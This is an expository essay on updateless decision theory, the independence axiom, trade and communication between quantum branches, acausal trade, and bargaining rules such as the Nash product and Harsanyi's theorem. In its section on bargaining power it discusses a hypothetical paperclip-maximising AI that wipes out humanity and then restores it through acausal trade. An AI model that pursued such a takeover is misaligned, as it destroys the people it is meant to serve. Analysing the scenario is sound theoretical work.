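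Updateless decision theory treats an agent as a program that takes observations and returns an action. The same program may run in more than one place, such as in two copies of the agent or in a predictor's model of it. An ordinary agent uses an observation to rule out possible worlds and then considers only those that remain. An updateless agent uses the observation only to find out which part of its policy applies. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities it had before it observed anything.

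In counterfactual mugging, paying on tails is the better policy, so an updateless agent pays when it sees tails. An updateless absent-minded driver would likewise follow the plan that was best as judged from the bar, even if he had not thought of it there.

The theory ranks policies by the same sum over possible worlds used to solve the vaccine game, so it keeps most of expected utility, and independence holds among the lotteries that different policies produce. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay made this point when he said that updateless agents violate only a "common sense" version of the axiom. These agents do give up consequentialism, because the best action on tails depends on what would have happened on heads.

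Dai accepted independence between possible worlds because only one of them is actual. The same fact makes it hard to see why anyone should pay the $100. People who know that the coin landed tails may not care how well they would have done on heads. The theory requires them to act on the values and probabilities they had before, but it doesn't give them a reason to start caring.

Another commenter offered a case in which the updateless policy is better whichever way the coin lands. A predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $1 in either case. Before asking, it has predicted what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and has penalized you, say by $1,000, if you would have refused. Someone who always pays loses $1, while someone who always refuses loses $1,000. At the moment of choosing, refusing still saves $1, because the predictor has already acted. This agent can wish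 she were updateless without caring about unreal worlds. Kendiukhov thought the example was more a problem for causal decision theory than for independence, and that seems right, since the result in one branch depends on the agent's disposition in the other.

### Does every argument for utility assume updating?

In a 2022 LessWrong comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further and called the concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. In Garrabrant's view, people should have abandoned utility theory after the discovery of updateless choice, but they failed to notice this.

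His claim fits Hammond's theorem well. Consequentialism is the assumption that the agent stops caring. Without it, the proof fails at the first step, and the dealer's trap depends on it too.

Fallenstein's defence of independence is a harder case, because she wrote it in preparation for a series on updateless reasoning. She imagines a perfectly rational artificial intelligence, which she calls a genie, choosing for you. The genie compares lookup tables that each specify what to do in every situation that could arise. It chooses a table once, so it never has to decide whether to keep to an earlier plan. Fallenstein still thinks its preferences should satisfy independence.

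Her example is a letter from a powerful being inviting you to bet on a coin. Correctly betting on heads wins $10,000, correctly betting on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3% chance that the being has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game and probably send you a book. Your bet doesn't affect whether the being is called away. You would bet on heads if you knew the being was still there, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew it had gone, so you should bet on heads now.

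Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and every other result would leave it as likely as before, you should already think it more likely than you do. Likewise, if one piece of news would make an action more attractive and no other news would make it less so, you should already find it more attractive than you do.

Kendiukhov replied that independence is almost trivially true for the genie, and that the mistake is to take an agent outside time as the model of a rational one. This concedes too much, because deciding outside time doesn't make the axiom trivial. The genie still has to choose among lotteries, and it could rank them by the squared rule, which gives a complete and transitive ordering but violates independence. The Allais choices violate it too, and they are single choices made before anything happens.

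Garrabrant's point is a better reply. The argument about the letter relies on the premise that if you knew the being was still there, you would ignore the book in deciding what you prefer. Someone who cares about the whole spread of possible prizes might not. The genie never updates, but the argument for its independence still depends on what an agent who did update would want.

This shows that an updateless agent who cares about unobserved possibilities can't take the axiom for granted. Garrabrant himself would allow an agent to prefer a toss between two outcomes to either of them, as Machina's mother does. But it doesn't show that the axiom is false for whole plans. Fallenstein's comparison with evidence is attractive, and most people would bet on heads for the reason she gives.

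### The 2026 debate

Kendiukhov's essay combines these ideas into a case for giving up expected utility altogether. Hammond's theorem allows for agents who violate independence without falling into traps. The choices people make in cases like Allais's could be a sensible response to their total risk. And researchers in several programmes have separately developed theories that weaken the axiom.

Thornley questioned the last of these arguments. Two of the theories on Kendiukhov's list, John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose. Their success is not evidence about how people ought to choose, although Buchak defends a rank-dependent theory as a standard of rationality. Kendiukhov answered that he was pointing to the convergence itself, whatever the theories were for. But if people often make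 a particular mistake, theories that describe them accurately will converge on that mistake too.

Thornley also gave the usual reply about disappointment in the Allais choices, and another commenter suggested a way to test it. The money would go to a charity that the chooser values, and the chooser would never find out how much it received. If people still choose the sure million in one case and the chance of five million in the other, their own disappointment can't be the reason. Thornley liked the idea but didn't know of any study that had tried it. One reader would still have made the Allais choices for a charity that badly needed the money, but not for a well-funded charity or for a friend who stood to win $10.

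Kendiukhov's own explanation of the Allais choices is that someone with a large safety net can take more risk with the rest. But as a commenter pointed out, people do the reverse in Allais's case. They play safe when the other 89 tickets pay a million and gamble when those tickets pay nothing.

The essay's most unusual argument comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Suppose a fair coin raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Your average gain is 5% per round, but one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep staking everything you will almost certainly be ruined. The agent judges bets by the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply like this, and by the amount of money when they add up. Kendiukhov argues that the common part of two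 gambles can therefore change which one she prefers, which violates independence. A commenter replied that an agent with a fixed logarithmic utility for final wealth would make the same choices. This agent is cautious when gains and losses multiply, and nearly neutral about risk when many small bets add up, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over small changes. Her preferences stay the same when her situation changes, so she satisfies the axiom. Kendiukhov answered that the two agents differ over large additive bets, which his agent judges by their average alone. The commenter thought this counted against his agent, since large bets risk the ruin she is meant to avoid.

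Economists have made related criticisms. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, rejects Peters's claim that expected utility theory doesn't predict this kind of attention to a sequence of gambles. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, writes that much work in ergodicity economics wrongly presents expected utility as suitable only for static problems. Even if Kendiukhov is right about the violation, the fact that his agent sticks to a plan is not evidence for resolute choice, because expected-utility maximisers stick to their plans too. As another commenter noted, he would need a case in which his agent carries out her plan even though judging afresh would lead her to abandon it.

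One reader asked whether artificial agents that obey independence would gain more resources in a free market than those that don't. The answer depends on how one measures success. Agents that maximise expected resources will do well by that measure, but other agents will do well by whatever measure they maximise, so such a contest can't be a neutral test of the axiom.

The 2009 version of updateless decision theory used expected utility even for uncertainty about mathematics, such as what a program will output before anyone has run it. Dai marked this as a temporary placeholder at the time, and wrote in the same 2026 discussion that, as far as Dai knew, how to handle such uncertainty was still an open problem. An updateless agent needs a way to handle it because the agent often can't be certain what a copy or a predictor will conclude about it.

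## How trade between branches could be carried out

Two people who will both exist after a split can trade between branches by signing an ordinary contract beforehand, which a court in each branch can enforce. Such a trade requires neither a predictor nor unusual resolve. Nesov's A and B can't sign anything before the split, so they would have to send each other messages or predict each other well enough to trade without them.

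### A contract signed before the split

Alice and Bob are waiting for a quantum measurement that will divide the world into two branches of equal weight. Alice will have an income of 9 in the left branch and 1 in the right, and Bob will have the reverse. They sign a contract under which whoever has 9 gives 4 to the other.

Suppose that each person's utility is the natural logarithm of income, so that an extra unit matters less to someone who is already rich.

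| | Left branch | Right branch | Mean log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, no contract | 9 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Bob, no contract | 1 | 9 | 1.10 |
| Either of them, with the contract | 5 | 5 | 1.61 |

In the left branch, Alice pays the Bob who is there with her, and in the right branch, Bob pays the Alice who is there with him. The recipient spends every unit in that same branch, so nothing crosses between the branches and the "usable utility" objection to Nesov's exchange doesn't apply.

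The economist Kenneth Arrow analysed agreements of this kind, called state-contingent claims, in 1953. A state-contingent claim, such as fire insurance, is a promise to deliver something if a particular state of the world occurs, and nothing otherwise. Arrow was thinking of a single actual world, but the contract works the same way if we replace "state" with "branch", except that Alice then has one successor who pays and another who gets paid.

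If the branches have unequal weights, the exchange rate changes. Suppose the left branch has a weight of 0.8 and the right 0.2. At fair odds, a promise of 1 unit in the left branch is worth a promise of 4 units in the right. Alice can give up 1.6 units in the left branch and receive 6.4 in the right, which leaves her with 7.4 in each branch and Bob with 2.6 in each. Her weighted log utility rises from 1.76 to 2.00, and his rises from 0.44 to 0.96.

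Trading like this doesn't violate separability. Alice prefers a larger income to a smaller one in each branch, whatever she has in the other. Under the contract, Bob pays in one branch only if Alice pays in the other. This links the incomes available to her in the two branches without changing her preferences.

People whose preferences aren't separable may have an extra reason to sign. Suppose utility equals income. Someone who adds up income by branch weight values both "9 and 1" and "5 and 5" at 5, so she gains nothing by signing. Someone who uses the squared rule, which penalises inequality between branches, values "9 and 1" at only 1 + ¼ × 8 = 3, so she gains 2 by signing.

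The contract needs two people who can agree before the split, and a public record afterwards of which result occurred. It also needs enforcement, because a selfish successor with an income of 9 won't want to pay. Both branches inherit the same contract and courts, so Alice doesn't have to be a resolute chooser.

A and B can't make such a contract because neither exists before the fork. Afterward, each exists only in its own branch, so neither can pay the other. A contract made before a fork can still pay out in a branch where one party is absent, as life insurance pays out only where the policyholder is dead. If A had existed before the fork and had cared about herons in B's branch, A could have paid for a reserve there in much the same way.

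A founder who lives before the fork could arrange the trade between the two future agents by leaving her estate in a trust that requires whichever agent develops to spend part of it on the other's values. But she would have to know what the agents will want before they exist, and courts would still have to be able to enforce the trust when they appear.

### Why branches don't normally exchange messages

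In ordinary quantum mechanics, states evolve linearly. If L evolves into L′ and R into R′, then aL + bR evolves into aL′ + bR′. The L′ part is the same whatever R contains, so nothing B does in R can change what A finds in L. Mandolesi explains that each branch therefore evolves as if the others did not exist, as long as interference between them is negligible.

Interference occurs when two parts of a quantum state evolve into the same state, so that their amplitudes add or cancel. Physicists can arrange this for a single electron. For two branches with people in them to interfere, every air molecule and particle of light that had recorded the difference between the branches would have to end up in the same state in both. The surroundings could lose some of these records by chance, but Mandolesi notes that the parts of the quantum state in which this happens have negligible weight.

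Sending a message would therefore require either a nonlinear law or control over every record that distinguishes the branches.

### The Everett phone

In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics to give experimenters something to test the standard theory against. Other physicists soon found that it allowed faster-than-light signals. In 1991 Joseph Polchinski showed how to change the theory to prevent such signals, but the new version allowed communication between branches, which he named the "Everett phone".

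*Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* describes his example. An observer measures whether the spin of an ion is up or down. She does nothing if it is up, and either leaves it alone or flips it if it is down. In Weinberg's nonlinear theory, her choice in the "down" branch affects the result of a later measurement in the "up" branch, so it sends a signal to her counterpart there. In the generalised quantum theory that the paper uses, decoherence keeps the branches independent, so she cannot send this signal.

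Bogdan Mielnik argued in his *Comments on* Polchinski's paper that the repair does not produce new nonlinear theories that respect causality. Polchinski also saw that a phone between branches might carry too weak a signal to use. In a passage quoted in *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014), he wrote that nonlinear effects would probably be "very much diluted by the enormous number of branches".

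In *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, Kaplan and Rajendran (2021) developed a nonlinear theory that they argue respects causality. In standard physics, an electric charge responds to the electromagnetic field in its own branch. In their theory, it also responds very slightly to the average field across the whole quantum state, with a strength set by a number, ε. If a voltage V is switched on in a branch of weight ½ and off everywhere else, a voltmeter in the other branches should show an extra εV/2. The effect doesn't require interference between branches, so it survives decoherence.

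A usable effect of this kind would make trade between branches very valuable. Kaplan and Rajendran point out that the branches could divide up a large computation, or any other work, and share the results. The effect would also undermine the case for separability, because a choice in one branch could change what people received in another, just as one copy's choice can affect another copy in the same building.

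Polkovnikov, Gramolin and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory*, looked for voltage leaking between branches. They generated random bits from quantum measurements. For each 1, their equipment applied 3 volts, and for each 0 it applied nothing and measured the voltage. Equipment can also leak voltage for ordinary reasons, so as a control they mixed in bits from a conventional random-number program, which should not produce branches with opposite results.

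The average reading was −0.307 nanovolts with the conventional bits, −0.316 with bits from an IBM quantum processor and −0.302 with bits from a nuclear spin in a diamond. The three averages are equal within the margin of error, so the size of ε is below 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ at 90% confidence. A real difference would have been evidence that other branches exist, because the effect vanishes if measurement leaves only one result.

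In *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry*, Broz, You and colleagues (2022) put a single trapped calcium ion into a superposition of two states of vibration and looked for signs that the electric field of one part was disturbing the other. They estimated ε at (5 ± 5.4) × 10⁻¹², which is consistent with zero. This is a more sensitive test of the theory, but the two parts of the ion's state had not decohered, so they were not attempting to communicate between branches with observers in them.

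The tightest of these limits comes from Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*. Instead of a voltage, they turned on a powerful radio-frequency source when the bit was 1. When the bit was 0, they used a receiver in a chamber at about 1.9 degrees above absolute zero to look for leaking power. They found none, which limits the size of ε to less than about 1.15 × 10⁻¹², roughly forty times tighter than the limit from the voltage test. In their model, the share of the power that leaks is ε²/4, so it is at most about three parts in 10²⁵.

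A computer ran this experiment, and the researchers were not allowed to see individual bits because reacting to one might have changed the timing in one branch relative to the other. The source in one branch has to be on at the same time as the receiver in the other. People who wanted to communicate between branches would have the same problem, since they would have to act at an agreed time even though events had gone differently in each branch.

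The tests don't prove that quantum mechanics is linear. In standard cosmology, galaxies grew from quantum fluctuations in the early universe, so there are branches with very different arrangements of matter. Kaplan and Rajendran point out that in the vast majority of them, Earth's location would be empty space. An experimenter here could then hardly change the average field across the branches, so the leak would be tiny even if ε were large. Polkovnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that cosmic history was mostly classical. But if the signal is too diluted to detect, two agents can't use it to trade.

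### Messages inside a sealed laboratory

Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, keeps the linear law and instead assumes complete control over the records. The scheme uses an old thought experiment, Wigner's friend, in which an outside controller can manipulate a sealed laboratory, including the person inside, as a single quantum system. It has five steps:

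1. The friend measures a particle and goes into room 0 or room 1, depending on the result. There are now two friends, in separate branches.
2. Each friend thinks of a message and writes it on a sheet of paper.
3. The controller runs everything in the laboratory backwards except the paper. Each friend returns to the state she was in when she entered her room, but her message survives.
4. The controller swaps the remaining differences between the branches, apart from the paper. These are the state of the particle, the label of the room and the friend's record of the result.
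5. The controller runs the laboratory forwards again. Each friend thinks of her own message again, then finds the other friend's message on the paper.

Violaris proves that no single operation can swap just the two sheets of paper for every pair of messages. The operation would have to leave "yes" alone if both friends wrote "yes", but turn "yes" into "no" if one wrote "yes" and the other "no", so the controller would need to know the messages before choosing it. Running the friends backwards avoids this problem because the only differences left, apart from the paper, are ones the controller knows about.

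The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that no information moves between the worlds. According to РБК-Україна's *Сигнал із паралельної реальності*, a Ukrainian news report based on an article in Popular Mechanics, he says that the process removes the message's writer from her branch and puts a copy in her place. The news report describes a version of the scheme in which the writer also has to forget the message. The current version, from September 2026, lets her remember it, but the objection about identity still applies. Violaris accepts that one could describe step 4 as turning each friend into the other rather than moving them between branches. On either description, a message written by someone in room 0 reaches someone who remembers being in room 1.

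That may be enough for trade. The friends could work on different mathematical problems, and each would end up with both solutions. Violaris suggests that finding a new proof this way would also be evidence that the other friend had really existed, assuming that only an experiencing agent can create new knowledge. Someone who rejects other worlds could deny that assumption and say that the physical process produced the proof without anyone experiencing it.

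The controller has to set all this up before the friends split and keep the laboratory perfectly sealed, because a single particle of light escaping through a window could carry away a record of which room the friend was in. Nobody can do this with a person, but the simplest version of the scheme needs only six quantum bits, and *Wigner's Friend as a Circuit* reports a version with five on IBM hardware. It describes the result as a transfer between parts of one circuit rather than physical signalling, and does not claim to test many-worlds against other interpretations.

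Even a perfect channel would not enforce a bargain. Each friend writes before she reads, and what she receives doesn't depend on what she wrote. If the problems are hard, a friend who cares only about herself would do best to write down anything and hope the other friend has done the work.

### Trading without any contact

Acausal trade is meant to work without a contract, a message or any physical influence. Nesov's exchange is an example, provided that A and B each value what happens in the other's branch. The trade also depends on three conditions:

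- Each agent can model the other well enough to know what it wants and predict what it will do.
- Each agent does its part only if it predicts that the other will do the same.
- Each agent still has a reason to do its part after learning which branch it is in.

Nesov says in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that each agent must be able to predict whether the other will keep to the deal, as the predictor can in counterfactual mugging. This condition is easier to meet if the other branch is real or if the agent chooses updatelessly.

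Neither agent ever finds out whether the other did its part. In ordinary trade, a supplier who cheats loses customers, and a customer who trusts the wrong supplier learns from it. In acausal trade, an agent could work for centuries on behalf of a partner that never existed and see no evidence of its mistake.

The participant who called Nesov's example a prisoner's dilemma made a related point. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The dilemma is the same whether the players are in two cells or two worlds. The critic agreed that rational agents would gain by cooperating, but said that this doesn't ensure they will. Any mechanism that produced cooperation between worlds should also produce it between cells, and Nesov hadn't described one.

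### Cooperation through prediction

One possible mechanism comes from an idea the discussion attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that two agents who know each other's source code should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play only once. If B can reliably predict what A will do, and serves A only when it predicts that A will serve B, then A can't get B's help while serving only itself, which is the outcome that made defection tempting. This meets the critic's demand for a mechanism that works between prisoners in separate cells, but only if the prisoners can reliably predict each other's choices.

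The predictions could be circular, because what A does depends on what B does, and vice versa. It would be consistent for both to serve each other, but also for neither to. In a 2019 paper on programs that have access to each other's code, Oesterheld proposed a solution. Each program cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Any chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain copies that, so both cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation from the other only 1% of the time.

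With these numbers, each program has to run an average of 99 nested simulations before it can act. This takes little compute when the programs are only a few lines long. Nesov similarly says that programs that don't run for long can prove things about each other and act on what they find. This approach is much less plausible for an agent as complicated as a person, whose code nobody has, in a branch that nobody can observe.

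### Cooperation through correlation

Under Oesterheld's 2017 proposal, an agent can trade without simulating anyone in particular. If many agents reason the same way, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. The extreme case is a pair of exact copies, like those in the vaccine game, who will press the same button even though neither influences the other.

We can work out how strong the correlation has to be in Nesov's example. Let q₁ be the probability that B serves A if A serves B, and q₀ the probability that B serves A if A serves itself. As before, p is the probability or weight of A's branch, and d is the share of their value that goods keep when they are in the other branch. Serving B costs A an expected pU1 and raises the expected benefit from B by (1 − p)dU2(q₁ − q₀), so A should serve B if

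(1 − p)dU2(q₁ − q₀) > pU1.

With equal weights and d = 1, q₁ − q₀ must be greater than U1/U2. With the earlier figures of 1 and 3, A's decision has to raise the probability of B's cooperation by more than about 33 percentage points. With the hundredfold advantage in Oesterheld's example, a rise of just over one percentage point is enough.

With a reliable predictor, q₁ − q₀ is close to 1, so the same formula covers mutual prediction. Causal decision theorists set the difference to zero because A's act has no effect on B, and conclude that A should never serve B. Evidential decision theorists still count the correlation. Anyone who thinks two strangers in separate cells should both defect because neither can influence the other will say the same about two strangers in separate branches.

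Even on the evidential view, A may have trouble finding a good trading partner, because acausal trade works best between agents that reason alike but have different values. Exact copies of A make the most closely correlated decisions, but they usually want the same things as A and so have little to trade. The largest gains come from trading with agents that have very different goals, and there is less reason to expect those agents to reason like A.

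A might also learn so much about itself that its act stops being useful evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose A notices, before deciding, that it finds the argument for cooperation convincing. A can already infer that similar agents will probably find it convincing too. If A then keeps everything for itself, it may only have to slightly lower its estimate of how likely they are to cooperate. This is a version of a familiar objection to evidential decision theory. A defender can reply that the other agents will notice the same opportunity to cheat, so A's response to it is evidence about theirs. The reply seems right for near copies of A, but is less certain for agents that resemble A only loosely.

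Another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that "cooperation" was the right word. An agent could make everyone better off just by changing how it makes decisions, without dealing with anybody, and the participant thought that calling this trade stretched the concept too far. In a later reply, the writer, apparently Nesov himself, agreed that it would be better to speak of a morally relevant interaction in which agents work on their own goals. He also rejected the way "Nesov_2009" had treated preferences. The change of wording doesn't affect the formula, but it is a useful reminder that two sides don't necessarily have a bargain just because both would benefit from one.

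### Finding a partner and paying for the search

A has to decide which of the countless possible agents to serve. One commenter thought this made such trade unworkable, because there are so many possible preferences that any particular set of values would get a negligible share of A's attention. Nesov answered that A doesn't care about unrealised preferences as such and can ignore any agent that wouldn't help it in return.

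That leaves fewer possible partners, but A still has to identify them. Nesov suggested that a shared recent history would help. If A's world and B's world were the same until last year, A can study the conditions from which B would have developed. The further back two histories diverge, the less A can know about what its partner would want. Nesov thought that most remote possibilities might average out to nothing specific.

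Research of this kind uses resources that A could have spent on its own goals. In Treutlein's model with square-root returns, agents who think the two types are equally common would still gain from trade if each spent less than half its resources on modelling the other. If each thinks the other type makes up only a quarter of the agents, spending a tenth of its resources on modelling would cancel the gain.

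Trade based on correlation is easier, since A needs only a rough idea of what agents that reason like it tend to want. But that idea may be wrong, and B gains nothing from three units of something it doesn't want.

### Threats

An agent that values things in another branch can also be threatened with their loss. Suppose B's branch already contains herons that are worth 2 units to A, and B adopts the policy of killing them unless A serves B. If the branches have equal weight, refusing lowers A's expected utility by ½ × 2 = 1, while serving B lowers it by only ½ × 1 = 0.5. If A takes B's policy as given, it should comply, even though B has done nothing for it. An agent that doesn't care about B's branch would be immune to this threat, but it couldn't benefit from trade with B either.

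A's best defence is a policy of never giving in to threats. If B can predict this, it has nothing to gain from the threat, and will leave the herons alone unless it enjoys killing them. But B could equally have a policy of carrying out its threats whatever it predicts A will do. In ordinary life the advantage often goes to whoever commits first and lets the other side know. Agents in separate branches can't show each other their commitments, and neither commits first in any sense that matters to the other. Each has to work out the other's policy, knowing that the other is doing the same.

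It can also be hard to say what counts as a threat. B's offer to spare the herons in return for A's help is fair if B would otherwise have drained the marsh to build houses, but it is blackmail if B would have left the marsh alone anyway. A can only infer what B would have done without the deal. The participant who objected to the word "cooperation" had the same worry about "blackmail", and doubted that anyone had drawn the line precisely.

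### Probability as bargaining power

Once A has found a willing partner, it has to decide how much to do for that partner. Nesov suggested that more probable agents should count for more, which another participant described as a form of bargaining power. His example was an AI system that cares only about paperclips, has wiped out humanity, and then realises that people might instead have built an AI that shared their values. The paperclip AI would restore humanity and give it a share of the future in exchange for similar treatment in that other world. The size of the share would depend on how likely people had been to succeed.

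The terms on which Nesov's two agents can trade depend on the probabilities of their branches. Suppose, as before, that each can make 1 unit for itself or 3 for the other, that d = 1, and that B devotes itself entirely to A. If their branches have equal weight, A gains even if it gives B all of its effort, and B gains as long as A gives it more than a third. If A's branch has a weight of 0.9 and B's has 0.1, A gains only if it gives less than a third of its effort, and B gains if A gives more than about 4%. A's work is now worth more because its branch is more probable, or has more weight, so A can get the same help by giving much less of its effort.

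A critic asked how anyone would calculate these probabilities, and why A should stop at the most recent fork. If A can look back to a time when B's world was still possible, it can also look back to a time when humanity might never have evolved. Suppose A and B are equally likely products of a civilisation that had a 10% chance of arising, and that a third agent, C, would have developed otherwise. A and B each have a probability of 50% when judged from the later fork, but 5% when judged from the earlier one, where C has 90%.

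A and B are still equal, so looking further back doesn't change their relative power, but it brings in C, which could have more to offer than both together. Nesov would presumably answer that A knows too little about C to trade with it. In that case, an agent's bargaining power depends on how well others can understand it as well as on how probable it is, and an agent that nobody can model has none. Under many-worlds, Born weights give A an objective measure of how much each branch counts, if A can work them out, but A can't learn from them what C wants.

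Probability also doesn't determine the final terms of the trade. When A's branch has a weight of 0.9, A would like to give little more than 4% of its effort, while B would like A to give nearly a third. They have to choose the same figure without talking to each other.

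## Whether preferences formed through trade obey independence

If A and B can settle how much each should do for the other, an observer could describe them as a single agent with one ranking of policies that cover both branches. In the discussion under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai asked whether all sufficiently reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should adopt such a compromise, and added that the compromise need not be an expected-utility ranking. So A and B might each satisfy independence while the pair violates it.

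Nesov replied that nobody's own preferences have to change, because merging is only a way of describing agents who cooperate. He required the compromise to be a Pareto improvement (better for somebody and worse for nobody) on anything a smaller group could arrange for itself. Dai recognised this as "the core" from cooperative game theory, the set of agreements that no group of players could improve on by making a separate agreement.

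The condition usually leaves many possible compromises. When A's branch has a weight of 0.9, A can give B anything from about 4% to a third of its effort. The agents need a further rule to choose among these compromises, and only some such rules satisfy independence.

### Adding up with fixed weights

The simplest rule gives each agent's expected utility a fixed weight and adds the results. For a lottery L over global outcomes,

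W(L) = w₁U₁(L) + w₂U₂(L),

where U₁ and U₂ are the two agents' expected utilities. Both are linear in the probabilities, so W is too. If we mix L and M with the same third lottery N, we get

W(pL + (1 − p)N) − W(pM + (1 − p)N) = p[W(L) − W(M)].

N has dropped out, so independence holds.

Each agent's best action in its own branch still depends on the other branch, as in Nesov's exchange. If A's and B's values get equal weight, A should make 3 units for B rather than 1 for itself, but if the other branch contained nobody to trade with, A would have no reason to give B's values any weight.

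The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this rule in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Economists had by then given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable individual utilities. Some of them let it be any function that suited one's ethical or political values. Harsanyi's theorem brought the sum back. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, list its assumptions:

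- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- The group's ranking respects the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

Everyone also uses the same probabilities. The group therefore ranks lotteries by a positively weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

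The theorem can't show that a compromise has to obey independence, because the second assumption already includes it. It also doesn't determine the weights, which change if we measure one person's utility in different units. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from choices between gambles needn't measure how well off anyone is.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives weighted sums of expected utilities without assuming that the group satisfies independence. He considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, and assumes that it can choose its policy at random before it starts. The pairs of expected utilities it can achieve then form a convex shape, one without dents, and every point on the shape's outer edge maximises some weighted sum. So any policy that can't be improved for one party without harming the other maximises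 some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

But this only shows that suitable weights exist for each set of options. If the options change, the parties may choose a policy that corresponds to different weights, and then no single weighted sum describes their choices.

In the trade between A and B, no fixed weights make a division that benefits both agents score higher than every other division. With a weight of 0.9 on A's branch, A maximizes the weighted sum by giving all of its effort to B if A's utility counts less than three times as much as B's, and none if it counts more. At exactly three times, every division scores the same. Critch lists such ties among the limits of his result, since they can include policies that leave one party worse off than having no deal.

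### Multiplying the gains

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose B devotes itself entirely to A, and A gives B a share x of its effort. A gains 0.3 − 0.9x and B gains 2.7x − 0.1. The product is greatest when x is 5/27, or about 18.5%. A then expects 1.03 rather than 0.9, and B expects 0.5 rather than 0.1.

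This suits agents who can't talk to each other, since each can calculate the same figure if both know the rule. They also don't need a common unit of utility, because doubling B's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

However, the Nash product violates independence. Suppose that both agents get 0 without a deal, and that two global outcomes are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to them. Each outcome has a product of 0, so the pair is indifferent between them. Independence then requires an even lottery between the outcomes to be as good as either one. But the lottery gives each agent an expected utility of ½, so its product is ½ × ½ = 0.25, and the pair prefers it to both outcomes.

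*On The Independence Axiom* lists several weaker conditions that decision theorists have used in place of independence. One of them, betweenness, requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. The Nash product also violates betweenness. For two agents, it belongs to another family on the list, in which a lottery's value is quadratic rather than linear in the probabilities.

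The violation comes from averaging before multiplying, as in an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, where a fair coin decides what two people get.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Average, then multiply | Multiply, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Winner takes all | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Someone who multiplies first assigns each global outcome a single utility and takes the expectation, so she satisfies independence. She cares whether people end up equal. Someone who averages first cares whether people have equal prospects, which isn't a feature of any one outcome.

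### Diamond's fair shake

The economist Peter Diamond used a similar example against Harsanyi in 1967. A planner can give a prize to the first of two people for certain, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. The prize is worth 1 to either person, so with equal weights their expected utilities sum to 1 in both cases, and Harsanyi's view implies that the planner should be indifferent. Diamond thought she should toss the coin because it gives the other person a "fair shake". He concluded that expected-utility theory should not govern social choices. Machina's mother, who tosses a coin for a single treat, has the same preference.

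Harsanyi replied in 1975 that planners should follow the same standards of rationality as everyone else. Sen pointed out that this assumes we know what those standards are. But Diamond's planner gives up more than independence. If she thinks it equally good for either person to have the prize, the result is equally good however the coin lands, yet she prefers the toss to giving one of them the prize outright. Mongin and Pivato note that she therefore also violates statewise dominance when it is extended to ties. Statewise dominance is the condition that a prospect with a better result in every state is better overall, and the extension adds that prospects with equally good results in every state are equally good. Many theories that reject independence keep dominance.

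Harsanyi's other reply was that the two people have already taken part in a "great lottery of life". Before anyone knew who they would be, each had an even chance of being the person who gets the prize, so a further coin toss adds nothing. Harsanyi thus treats uncertainty about which person one is in the same way as uncertainty about a coin toss. Simon Grant and colleagues later argued that the two kinds of uncertainty may call for different axioms. The reply also has little force for traders like A and B, who already know who they are when they consider a deal.

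If many-worlds is true and the coin toss in Diamond's example is a quantum measurement, the toss leads to a single global outcome in which each person gets the prize in half the branches by weight. A planner who prefers this to giving the first person the prize in every branch violates only separability across branches, as the composer does. She can still satisfy independence and dominance among global outcomes, because there is no longer a state in which only one of the branches exists.

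### The couple who might move to California

Garrabrant, who called expected-utility maximisation a mistake, defends preferences like these under the name geometric rationality. An agent with several sets of interests, such as those of the members of a household, works out the expected utility for each set and takes the geometric mean. For two equally weighted sets, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so it ranks lotteries just as the Nash product does.

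His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. They plan to accept the offer if it comes, and since that plan already does so much for Bob, they decide to move to Atlanta if it doesn't.

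Garrabrant gives no numbers, but we can reproduce the reversal by making California worth 1 to Alice and 6 to Bob.

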